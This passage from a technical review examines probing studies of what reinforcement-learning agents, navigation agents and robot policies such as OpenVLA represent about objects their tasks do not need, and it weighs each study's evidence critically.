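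Jaffe and colleagues found that the angle between a network's codes for the target and the flankers predicted how many flanker errors it made. They had expected networks with less flanker information to make fewer of these errors, but decoding accuracy for the flankers did not predict errors in any layer. A layer's activity can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. If changing the target moves the point in one set of directions and changing the flankers moves it in another set at right angles, a later layer can read the target without interference. The researchers scored the alignment of the two sets from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (parallel). From the fourth layer on, networks with lower alignment made fewer flanker errors.

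They also trained 75 networks of the same design on the correct answers alone, which made the flankers irrelevant to the training objective as well. These networks were no less accurate when the flankers pointed the wrong way, and their target and flanker codes were closer to orthogonal. Probes still recovered the flankers' direction from the last two convolutional layers about as well as in the networks fitted to players. This is good evidence that a network can encode an irrelevant object without using it, although the researchers did not intervene on the flanker code to confirm this.

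### Replacing labelled answers with reward

A reward gives a network less information than a label does, because it indicates only how well an attempt went and not which answer was right, so learning from reward might preserve even less of what the task does not need. In *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex* (2021), Granato, Cartoni and colleagues varied the share of learning driven by reward. Each of their 64 images showed a single shape on a black background, and together the images covered every combination of four colours, four shapes and four sizes. The network had to sort the images by colour, shape or size, with a different response for each of the four values of that property.

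The layer under study had 10 or 50 units and sat on top of a layer that the researchers had trained beforehand. After each trial, its weights $w$ changed by

$$\Delta w=\lambda\,\Delta w_{\text{unsupervised}}+(1-\lambda)\,\Delta w_{\text{reward}}$$

The unsupervised part adjusts the layer to regenerate its own input, whatever the task. The reward part strengthens random variations in the layer's activity that led to more reward than expected. In 1,016 simulations at five settings of $\lambda$, the error in regenerating the original image correlated positively with the level of reward learning (0.68). Granato and colleagues concluded that reward learning causes a progressive loss of information about the image.

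The design supports a weaker conclusion. The five settings of $\lambda$ were 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0, so even the condition labelled "low" reward learning gave reward a weight of 0.9. The reward part also had a learning rate ten times higher, which made the ratio between the two step sizes 90 to 1 in that condition. No simulation came near an equal mix, so the correlation does not describe what happens as reward learning grows from a tenth to half of the total.

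The way they measured the loss of information is a bigger problem. The unsupervised part trains the layer to regenerate its input, so weakening that part should raise the regeneration error whether or not the layer loses information. With reward alone, nothing trains the layer to do this. The layer might distinguish a large red circle from a small one but still produce a poor picture of both. A probe fitted to the layer's activity could have tested whether the information was still there, as it did for Hermann and Lampinen.

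The regenerated pictures are stronger evidence than the correlation. With more reward learning, networks that sorted by colour produced shapeless coloured blobs, those that sorted by shape produced typical shapes without colour or size, and those that sorted by size produced colourless blobs of different sizes. If the networks had only become worse at drawing in general, their pictures would not have kept exactly the property each task needed.

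Discarding detail also improved performance when the layer was small. With 10 units and sorting by shape, the unsupervised rule alone reached a reward of 0.75 out of 1, and the best mix reached 0.95. With 50 units, the scores were 0.93 and 0.97, because the layer had room for both relevant and irrelevant features. The reward came right after each response and measured how close it was to the correct one, so these experiments cannot show what happens when an agent must act for many steps before receiving a reward.

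### Value learning and policy learning in a maze

In a task with many steps, a network can learn either how much reward to expect or which action to take, and the two require different information. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared them in a maze where an agent had to make six correct turns to reach a goal. They trained one network with DQN, which learns the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one, and another with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns values only to help with that. Both networks saw the maze from above, had the same layers up to the output, and learned to solve the maze.

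The researchers then recorded each network's activity at every position and used cosine similarity to compare the patterns within two kinds of pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first kind paired positions that play the same role in the maze, such as mirror images. This notion of sameness extends bisimulation by allowing actions to swap names, so that "left" in one place can match "right" in the other. The second kind paired positions with the same best action.

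A network that learns values has reason to treat two places alike if they are worth the same, even if the best action differs. For example, two dead ends on opposite sides of the corridor that leads to the goal, both three steps away from it, have the same value, but the agent has to go right from one and left from the other. A network that learns a policy has reason to treat two places alike if the best move from both is up, even if their values differ because one is next to the goal and the other is twenty steps away.

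In line with this pattern, DQN's activity was similar for positions with the same role and much less similar for positions that only shared a best action, while PPO's activity showed the reverse. The two groupings overlap too little to explain the difference. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% had the same role and 30% shared a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action also had the same role.

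DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN reuses old data while PPO learns from fresh attempts. Halvagal and colleagues therefore added a version of SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from fresh attempts. Its activity resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference comes from the objective. They ran this comparison on a smaller maze and gave SARSA extra reward for getting closer to the goal. The extra reward weakens the control somewhat, because positions with the same role are equally far from the goal, so the reward itself may have taught the network to group them.

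A network can still distinguish two positions that produce similar activity. DQN, for example, must output different actions for the two dead ends, so it has to keep some difference between them. Similarity scores can also miss features that a network represents. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to report both the easy and the hard binary feature, and its pattern of similarities closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. Because one prominent feature can dominate the score in this way, PPO may represent more about the agent's location than its scores suggest.

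The difference between algorithms was also weaker outside the maze. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, both algorithms produced similar activity for situations that called for the same action, but only DQN did so for mirror images. In the video game Pong, DQN's response to mirror images was only slightly stronger than its baseline.

The maze result suggests that a penalty for a broken vase may affect value learning and policy learning differently. In the earlier example, an evening inspection leads to a penalty if the vase is broken. Once the arm has passed the vase, the expected reward depends on the vase's condition, but the best way to reach the cup does not. Training a network to predict values therefore encourages it to represent the damage, while training it to learn only a policy does not.

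### Separating the actor from the critic

Many agents use a single representation for both actor and critic. PPO's did in the maze, and its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when each has its own. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and measured the mutual information

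$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about a quantity. Mutual information is zero when knowing $X$ tells us nothing about $Y$, and it grows as $X$ narrows down what $Y$ can be. Below, $Z$ is the representation at one step and $Z'$ the representation at the next. $L$ is the game level, $V$ the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, and $A$ the action it took between the two steps. The percentages give the change from a shared representation.

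| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the reward to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Identifying the action from the steps before and after it | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The last row has the largest changes. After separation, the actor's representation had a twenty-fifth as much information linking consecutive steps as the shared representation, while the critic's had more than four times as much. Garcin and colleagues explain the actor's decrease with the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. An ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". If defects occur at random, knowing that one part is good does not help predict whether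 the next one is, so $I(Z;Z')$ is zero even though the agent never makes a mistake.

The critic has to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. That number falls by one at each step, so each internal state largely determines the next. However, the ideal critic's representation would be useless for inspection because it does not distinguish good parts from defective ones. In Procgen, agents with separate representations outperformed agents with shared ones, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. The actor's loss of information clearly did not hurt its play.

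The separate actor probably did not drop everything that persists, such as the position of a stationary vase, even though its representation showed almost no link between consecutive steps. It still extracted about 52% of the information about the level that its observations contained, compared with 65% for the shared representation. The level stays the same for a whole episode, so what the actor keeps about it should link consecutive steps, as a stationary vase's position would.

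The estimate probably missed some of that link. Garcin and colleagues calculated mutual information from the distances between activity patterns in a sample of 4,096 time steps. This method mainly detects the differences that dominate those distances, so it can miss a weak signal that a probe would find. They report that their results changed little with the estimator's settings, but also that it sometimes underestimates mutual information for complex observations. The 96% fall is therefore good evidence that the actor's representation reorganised around the choice of action, but weaker evidence that it erased what persists.

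The agents being compared also had different experiences. The separate actor held 37% more information about value, although it was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the critic, whose estimates steer the actor's learning and can lead it to collect experience more informative about value. The actor extracted roughly 90% of the available information whether or not it was separate from the critic. Some of the changes in the table may therefore reflect what the agents encountered as well as how their networks encoded it.

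Even if critics hold more information about the surroundings, the robot may not benefit from it after training, because the actor chooses the movements on its own and engineers can leave the critic out of the finished robot. If a probe finds the vase in a separate critic, we still don't know whether the actor has access to that information.

### What MuZero can predict

MuZero chooses its moves by using a learned model to predict the rewards and values that different sequences of actions would lead to. Training checks those predictions against experience but never requires the model to predict the next image, in keeping with the idea of value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested such models in Cart Pole, the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and the video game Breakout, comparing the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of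 actions with the reward the sequence actually earned.

For the agent's own behaviour, the model's prediction errors were near zero a few steps ahead but grew over sequences of five or ten steps. He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policy that the same agent learned later.

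These errors limited what the agent could work out by planning. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions that its learned policy favours. When it searched with the learned model but without that guidance, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did only moderately well in Cart Pole. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, guided planning improved on the learned policy alone, but much less than planning with a perfect model of the game did.

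A robot with a model like this would predict ordinary reaches for the cup best and, if it rarely makes them, sideways sweeps into the vase worst. This weakness would seldom show in normal use, because the guidance that speeds up the search also keeps the search away from actions the model predicts badly. It could show when something unusual forces the robot to consider a movement it has hardly ever tried.

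The experiment does not show whether MuZero's objective caused the poor predictions. Any learned model tends to be poor at predicting the results of actions that are rare in its training data, and He and colleagues did not compare MuZero with a model trained to predict images. They suggest that richer training might help a model generalise better when data are scarce, but leave this to future work. They also measured only predicted reward, and a model that wrongly predicts the reward for hitting a vase might still represent where the vase is.

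### From single features to whole objects

Most of these networks were far smaller than a robot policy. The maze networks had two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units, and Granato and colleagues studied a layer with at most 50 units. In their comparison, irrelevant features did much less harm in the larger layer, so a large robot policy may have enough capacity to represent the vase as well as the cup. A large robot policy also usually starts from a pretrained network that already represents many objects, whereas most of these experiments began with random weights or with features learned from the same simple images.

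The features were also artificial. Shape and colour varied independently, and in most experiments the network learned only one task, so a feature it did not need never became useful for another goal. A household robot has to fetch plates as well as cups, so a feature that is irrelevant to one task may matter for the next. In real rooms, the position of a vase is also related to the positions of the table, the wall and the cup, so a network that represents those may carry some information about the vase. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that this information could be limited, because the network often suppressed a correlated feature about as much as an independent one.

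Few of the experiments tested whole objects. The one with flanking birds came close, but those birds look like the target and always appear beside it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) provide a clearer test in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, using a simple game where a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. Before any training with reward, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from what it saw before and after. The paddle's movement reveals the action, so the network could ignore the fruit. Their probe located the fruit poorly, and agents that then played using this frozen representation learned more slowly and scored lower. The fruit remained poorly represented when they added coloured circles to the background.

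A network trained to predict what it would see next, given the agent's action, kept both the paddle and the fruit. The fruit was therefore lost because of the objective, not because the network was too small to represent both objects. That objective used no reward, so the result does not show that training with reward would also lose the fruit. In the game itself, an agent rewarded for catching fruit has good reason to represent it. An agent has no such reason to represent a vase that its arm never touches, and the vase also gives no clue to how the arm moved.

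## Probing what navigation agents know about the rooms they cross

An agent trained to find its way through houses passes many objects it does not need. A sofa, for example, matters to the task only when it blocks the agent's path. Simulators record the position of everything in the house, so researchers can easily label scenes for a probe and test what the agent has learned about its surroundings from reward.

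### Free space and collisions

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduced a probing method called iSEE and applied it to agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Some agents had to find a named object, and others had to reach a given point, with a sensor that reported the point's distance and direction at every step. For each task, one agent processed images with ResNet18, an image network pretrained on photographs and kept frozen, and another used a five-layer network trained with the rest of the agent. Every agent combined the image and the goal in a memory of 512 units, which it updated at each step and used to choose its action.

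Trained agents rarely bump into things or retrace their steps, so their own paths contain few examples of these events. The researchers therefore had a person steer through the rooms, colliding and backtracking on purpose, and made the four trained agents and an untrained baseline for each follow the same paths. They fitted the probes to recordings of the memory units from about 28,000 steps and tested them on 20,000 steps from other rooms. The probes were gradient-boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and can find patterns that a linear probe would miss.

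One probe had to predict whether the agent could stand at various points around it. For the nearest point straight ahead, the probe reached an AUC of 0.75 on the object-finding agent with ResNet18. Given one step with free space ahead and another with an obstacle, it scores the free one higher 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe did worse for points to the side and worst for points behind. The agent's untrained baseline used the same frozen visual encoder and scored much lower, so training must have changed the memory to retain this information.

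The same agent also gave the best scores for whether the target was visible and whether the agent had already visited a spot. It was the only object-finding agent reasonably good at the task, succeeding in 46% of episodes, compared with 12% for the agent with the small vision network.

But probes predicted collisions poorly in all four object-navigation networks, and hardly better after training than before. A collision is a forward step into a space that isn't free, so a network has to combine the obstacle with the action to detect one. Hermann and Lampinen's networks also tended to lose combined features. The human paths may also have lowered the score. They included deliberate collisions, which are unfamiliar input to the memory of an agent that rarely collides and has had little practice at representing them.

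### Why an untrained network could predict free space

The point-finding agents reached the goal much more often, in 93% and 88% of episodes. Probes predicted free space from these agents' memories at every angle, even behind the agents, but probes of the untrained baselines could do this too.

To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time. With a blank image, the agent had only the distance and direction of its target, and the probes performed best for the space behind the agent. The researchers suggest that a change in distance shows the agent has just moved, so the space it left must be free. A memory with random weights still mixes recent sensor readings, so it may keep enough information for a probe to predict that this space is free.

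When the sensor readings were replaced with noise and the image was kept, free space in view became easier to predict than free space behind the agent. Training did not improve predictions of the space in view for the agent with ResNet18, because features learned from photographs were already sufficient. It did improve them for the agent with the small vision network, whose untrained baseline was worse at predicting the space ahead.

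The object-finding agent's good free-space score therefore reflected learning, while the score of the point-finding agent with ResNet18 mostly reflected its inputs and pretrained vision. Without the baselines, the point-finding agents would have looked like stronger evidence that navigation training teaches agents about layout.

### Removing the information

The researchers then tested whether the agents used the information the probes had detected. They ranked the memory units by how much each contributed to a probe's predictions, then switched off the top ones by fixing each at its average activity.

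In the object-finding agent with ResNet18, switching off ten units linked to the target's visibility sharply reduced path efficiency, a score from Anderson and colleagues that rewards short successful routes. Switching off 50 random units had little effect. Switching off the units linked to free space reduced efficiency less than switching off the target units did, and it raised the success rate, which the researchers suggest happened because the agent explored more. In the point-finding agent with the small vision network, switching off 50 free-space units had almost no effect, but switching off six units linked to the target's distance drastically reduced performance.

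The object-finding agent clearly used its information about the target and probably made some use of its information about free space. The point-finding agent seems to have encoded information about free space without using it. This second conclusion is less certain, because the other 462 units may have carried enough of that information to replace what was lost.

A unit can also carry several kinds of information. When Dwivedi and colleagues switched off the 50 units most useful for predicting the point-finding agent's distance from its starting place, its success rate fell almost to zero. Six of those units were also among the best for predicting the distance to the target, and the researchers attributed the drop to those six. The rise in success after free-space units were switched off could likewise be due to other information those units carried.

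In another test, they switched off half the units that had not helped predict any of the facts the agent had learned. Success fell from 88% to 58% in the point-finding agent and from 46% to 42% in the object-finding agent. The agents therefore relied on information that none of the probes covered. The free-space probe treated every obstacle alike, so it could not show whether an agent distinguished a sofa from a wall.

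### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Blind agents provide the strongest evidence that reward alone can teach an agent about layout. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in scanned houses using only a sensor for their own movement. The agents were rewarded for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and neither the reward nor the network's design required a map. In unfamiliar houses, they succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. A simple rule that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits had a path efficiency of only 46%, even when an oracle told it which way to turn at each wall.

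After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers then copied its memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to start from such memories, and sent it on the same journey. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had never touched. The memory was equally useful for the journey back.

The improvement from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one that an untrained network had built along the same route, scored roughly 72%, well above the first agent. The gap of about 13 points between them and second agents with a trained memory is the fairer estimate, and it is still large.

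A transplant shows that a second agent can use the information, but not that the first one did. In a separate test, the researchers limited how far back the first agent's memory reached. The agent almost never succeeded with no memory, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. It was therefore using information from many steps earlier, although this test does not show that the information took the form of a map.

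Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path, using the agent's memory. The overlap between the predicted and true plans, as a share of the area that either one covered, averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some of the plan comes from the drawing network's own knowledge of houses, since it often added a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed.

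Unlike the agents in iSEE, the blind agents kept very accurate information about collisions in memory. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96%. A blind agent can find walls only by hitting them, so it needs this information much more than an agent with a camera does.

This comparison supports the idea that agents keep what they need, but the two studies differ in other ways. The blind agents followed their own paths, and their probe was trained on a million examples instead of 28,000. The blind agents also received their exact position, which reveals a collision when a forward step fails to change it. The position sensor probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because iSEE's point-finding agents had readings of distance and direction, and probes still could not predict their collisions.

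The blind agents did not remember everything about their journeys. A network used to reconstruct their earlier positions made larger errors for detours that looped back on themselves. These loops appeared in 62% of the 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand. The agents received their position at every step, so the larger errors fit the explanation that they encoded the information and then lost it. Forgetting a dead end does little harm if the agent never has to return to it, but a household robot may later need to fetch something from there.

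Results for sighted agents were mixed. For an agent with a depth camera, a trained memory scored slightly lower than an untrained one on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent with a camera can look at a wall again on reaching it, so it has less need to remember it. The researchers similarly suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution.

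### Knowing where objects are without knowing what they are

Most navigation tasks require an agent to know that something is in the way, but not what it is. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tested a particularly clear case in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*. Their agent explored a room with objects of 50 kinds in ten colours, and earned a reward of 1 for each object it visited for the first time. Once it had visited them all, the rewards became available again. The agent had to find the objects, but their kind and colour did not affect the reward.

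At the end of each episode, a second network, the probe, used the agent's memory to answer questions such as "What shape is the red object?" Training the probe did not affect the agent. Although the agent had learned to visit every object in the room more than once, the probe gave the right shape 4% of the time and the right colour 10% of the time. These rates were the same as when the agent's images were blank. More powerful versions of the probe did no better on shape.

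The information was available to the agent. When Das and colleagues also trained another agent to generate the images it would see next, the scores rose to 72% for shape and 81% for colour. The memory of the agent trained only on reward still held some information. It scored 34% on questions about how many objects had a given shape and 38% on the equivalent questions about colour, against 24% for both with blank images.

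Because the questions came at the end of the episode, these results measure what the agent remembered. Its image layers may have encoded each object's colour while the object was in view, and its memory may then have lost that information. Das and colleagues also had no untrained baseline, so it is unclear whether reward training removed the information or failed to add it.

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, probed agents with much richer inputs. Their agents searched scanned houses for objects such as chairs, and received the category of the object at every pixel as well as the ordinary image. Training also rewarded exploration and included six auxiliary objectives, such as predicting the agent's own actions. If anything, these additions should have led the agents to represent more than reward alone would.

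Linear probes recovered how much time had passed and the largest view of the goal so far, though neither very precisely. They recovered little about the room's category or how long the agent had spent in its current location. The time step alone predicted both of these better than any part of the memory did. For the distance to the goal, $R^2$ was at most about 0.1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

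The low score for distance is not very surprising, because an agent in an unfamiliar house cannot know how far away an object is before seeing it. The probe's failure to find room category is more informative, since labelled beds and sinks should make bedrooms and bathrooms easy to recognise. However, a linear probe could have missed a nonlinear representation of room category.

Ye and colleagues also tried to test whether the agent used its record of time. Some agents saw the goal and walked past it, perhaps because they still had time to collect exploration rewards. The researchers tried to stop this by setting the time signal in the agent's memory to a value near the end of the episode, but they could not stop it without making the agent worse overall. The signal seems to be connected to behaviour, but the intervention does not show how.

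A small maze experiment in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) tracked how agents represented one landmark during training. The landmark was a pink wall that blocked a shortcut in some episodes and was absent in others. In most agents, the memory units became less sensitive to whether the wall was there early in training, while they were developing a stable code for location, and more sensitive later. The early drop was smaller in agents that saw the wall more often. But by the end of training, the strongest responses were in agents that had learned to take the shortcut reliably, even though they had seen the wall less often.

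Using a landmark to plan a route seems to matter more than seeing it often. The measure does not isolate the wall's colour, because removing the wall also opens a gap, and a unit could respond to either. Still, the result suggests that showing a robot thousands of vases may do little to improve how it represents them unless the vases sometimes change what it should do.

Together, these studies suggest that navigation agents keep the parts of a layout that help them move but often lose the identity of the objects in it. The evidence for layout is stronger because, in the blind agents, it includes untrained baselines and a transplant that changed behaviour, although the results for sighted agents are weaker. The evidence on identity comes mainly from failed probes of agents with different inputs, rewards and tasks. A better test would probe one agent for both the position and the identity of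 the same object.

### How the goal changes what the agent sees

A goal also affects training by determining where the agent goes and looks. The agents that Ye and colleagues probed could tilt their cameras, and they spent most of their steps facing the floor. This made a distant goal harder to spot and did little to help them avoid obstacles, since there were few on the floor. The researchers suggest that the simpler image made it easier for the agents to keep their memory stable. Facing the floor may also explain why the agents knew so little about rooms, since they would have missed most of the furniture.

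A study of visual layers also points to the importance of what agents see. In *Insights on Visual Representations for Embodied Navigation Tasks*, Wijmans, Straub and colleagues (2019) randomly split the target objects in one scanned environment into two halves and trained separate agents to find each half. By a correlation-based measure, networks from different groups were as similar as networks from the same group. The visual layers should have differed between groups if training erased whatever was not a target. Visual layers trained on one half of the objects and then frozen also worked well for finding the other half.

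The layers did diverge when the researchers chose targets in separate parts of the environment, so that the agents rarely saw the same places. What the agents saw on the way affected the layers more than which object they had to find. In a later version of the study, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) found that the divergence was smaller in ResNets than in SqueezeNet, the compact image network used in the original experiment.

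Both groups might have learned only walls and free space, so similar visual layers do not necessarily contain the identities of all the objects. The successful transfer is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers mention that an agent with a larger policy could do very well with frozen, random visual layers. Good performance therefore does not require the visual layers to have learned anything about the objects. The study does suggest that the choice of target has little effect on the early visual layers, and that any neglect of other objects is more likely to appear in later layers.

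*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) separates experience from the training objective more cleanly. The same model always learned to predict what a simulated agent would observe next, and only the agent's tendency to explore or pursue reward changed. The model's representations were spatially organised when the agent explored and disrupted when it pursued reward. Models that learned from the recorded paths of real mice showed a similar difference. A robot that always takes the direct route to the cup could therefore end up with a poor representation of the room even if its training objective covered everything it saw.

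### Probes of newer agents

Most of the agents above are small by current standards, and all of them ran in simulators. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a fast-moving physical robot over 262 navigation episodes. They found that its memory held elements of the scene's structure, information gathered while exploring, and fairly precise plans that extended only a limited distance ahead. Sighted agents can therefore remember some of the layout, but this falls short of the detailed floor plan that the earlier depth-camera experiment tested for.

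Recent studies also focus more on whether agents use the information. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), an agent learned from sparse rewards in thousands of small mazes, seeing only the three-by-three patch of squares around it. Its memory developed a structured representation of space, and disturbing the most informative part of it halved the agent's success.

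*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes predicted from the agent's memory which squares it would step on and which way it would push the boxes. The study compared these with probes of the raw game board, to check that the probes were not computing the plan themselves. These methods are better than those of the older studies, but they have mostly been used to study layout, plans and objects that matter to the task, such as the boxes in Sokoban.

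A newer robot-navigation system shows how misleading a failed probe can be. *LCLA* (2026) starts with a teacher that has access to the true positions of the goal and obstacles, then trains a second network to reproduce the teacher's internal code from images and a language instruction. Linear probes recovered the distance to the nearest obstacle almost perfectly from the teacher's code ($R^2$ = 0.989), but scored near zero on the second network, both for that distance and for the position and distance of the goal.

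Yet when the researchers passed both codes through the same action layers, the resulting steering directions matched 84.3% of the time. The correlations between the wheel commands were more modest, at 0.56 and 0.60, and the match in steering direction would mean less if the teacher nearly always turned the same way. Even so, the second network must have carried some information about where to go that the linear probes did not detect. It could also have carried information about obstacles that the probes missed.

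## Probing robot policies and language-model agents built on pretrained networks

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) start from a pretrained network that can already name a vase in a photograph. If a robot controlled by such a model ignores a vase, its network probably did learn about vases at some point, but robot training may have erased that knowledge or left it with no effect on the arm. However, a network can recognize a vase without representing exactly where it is, so the pretrained network may never have encoded the vase's position.

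The knowledge a policy inherits from pretraining helps it control a robot. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small robot policy of 49 million parameters. It succeeded in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, when its image network started from pretrained features, but in only 78.1% when that network started from random weights. The demonstrations alone therefore taught the policy poorer visual features than pretraining could provide.

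### What training on actions does to general visual knowledge

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this knowledge survives in OpenVLA, an open robot policy with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,400 demonstrations in which a simulated arm moved 16 kinds of object across 16 tables. They then froze the network and fitted a linear probe to its intermediate visual layers to classify photographs from ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories.

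Its accuracy was 79.88% before fine-tuning and 77.48% afterwards. This 2.4-point loss is small on a test where guessing would score about 1%, though the researchers call it substantial. They give only one figure for each model, so it is unclear how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

The comparison probably misses part of the damage, because OpenVLA had already trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations before this experiment began. The 79.88% is therefore the score of a robot policy, not of the original vision-language model. The probe also tests general categories in ordinary photographs. A network could get worse at classifying these photographs and still track every object on its own table, or it could keep its score and stop representing an object its task does not involve, such as a vase.

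In a second test, Kachaev and colleagues compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model that OpenVLA was built from. They simulated scenes with several boards, each showing a picture such as a traffic sign or a coloured shape. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that the instruction described. PrismaticVLM was given the same scenes as still images and asked whether the board was there and where. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The last column is for a version of OpenVLA trained with the repair described below.

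| Picture on the board | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Odd or even number | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| Laundry symbol | 37 | 30 | 29 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Traffic sign | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Arrow direction | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Weather icon | 62 | 32 | 27 |
| Public information sign | 62 | 24 | 30 |

OpenVLA did worse on everything except colour, and much worse on most symbols. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour was retained because it is useful for control and common in robot data, whereas weather icons are neither. Hermann and Lampinen saw a similar effect in small image networks, where training weakened the properties that the task did not need.

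However, one model was tested on answering a question and the other on moving an arm. A policy that still recognised a yield sign, but whose arm movements did not depend on it, would score as badly as one that had forgotten the sign. The researchers placed the carrot where the arm could always grasp it, which rules out poor grasping as the cause but doesn't show whether the policy had forgotten the sign or just didn't use what it recognised. The ImageNet probe measures forgetting alone, and it showed much less of it.

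### Repairing the features

To limit the damage, Kachaev and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos(u_j,z_j)$$

The first part is the usual loss for predicting the demonstrated actions. For the second part, a separate, frozen image network called the teacher turns each of the $k$ patches of the camera image into a vector $z_j$. The vector $u_j$ is OpenVLA's middle-layer activation for the same patch, converted to the teacher's format. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so training pulls OpenVLA's features towards the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ worked best at 0.2.

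With this term, the probe's accuracy rose to 82.13%, above the 79.88% measured before fine-tuning. OpenVLA had always classified photographs less accurately than its teacher, which scored 87.31%, so the gain over the earlier level looks like new knowledge copied from the teacher rather than old knowledge preserved.

The policy also coped better with unfamiliar situations. Average success rose from 53% to 61% in tests with new objects, reworded instructions or several candidate objects, and from 66% to 72% in tests with altered textures and backgrounds. It rose from 33% to 39% in tests where the starting positions changed or the object moved partway through, although it did not improve in the moving-object test alone. Better features probably caused these gains, but this doesn't prove forgetting caused the original failures, since features better than the original ones could help even a policy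 that had forgotten nothing.

The part that converts OpenVLA's activity to the teacher's format has to stay fixed. When the researchers trained it too, success in the tests with new objects and instructions dropped from 61% to 54%. They think the converter learned to imitate the teacher by itself, which satisfied the extra term without changing OpenVLA's features much. This resembles the problem of probes that are too powerful.

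Aligning the middle layers worked better than aligning the early layers, the late layers or the image encoder that feeds them. Kachaev and colleagues infer that most of the damage is in the middle and later layers, where image and instruction combine. This evidence is only indirect, because the layers where a repair helps most may not be the most damaged ones.

Freezing the image encoder preserves its knowledge but can make the policy much worse. With a frozen encoder, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 5% of trials in every test. Freezing lowered the score of Chen and colleagues' small policy on LIBERO by 19.8 points, a large loss but far from total failure. Good control seems to require some adaptation of the visual features, and the question is how much general knowledge the encoder has to lose in the process.

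Chen and colleagues also found that passing on less visual detail can help. Their policy summarised each camera image in 48 vectors, and success fell from 97.0% to 83.2% when they passed on all 256 image patches instead. LIBERO's test scenes closely follow its demonstrations, so a policy can score well there after discarding much that would matter in a real kitchen.

The alignment term of Kachaev and colleagues covers every patch of the image, including any that show a vase, so it pushes the network to represent objects that the action loss ignores. We cannot tell from ImageNet photographs whether it improves the network's representation of the vase.

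### A target that is encoded but does not steer the arm

Jiang and colleagues provide the clearest case of disuse. As described earlier, when they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, the robot usually still fetched the original one. The failure was just as strong on real robots. One model picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the newly requested one in 5.8%, and a second model did so in 90.8% and 3.3%.

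Each simulated scene held six objects, and the demonstrations for that scene concerned only one of them. The newly requested object was one of the other five. These were targets in other scenes, so the policies had trained on fetching them and had probably learned to recognise and grasp them. This is close to the case of the plate that a robot must fetch after the cup.

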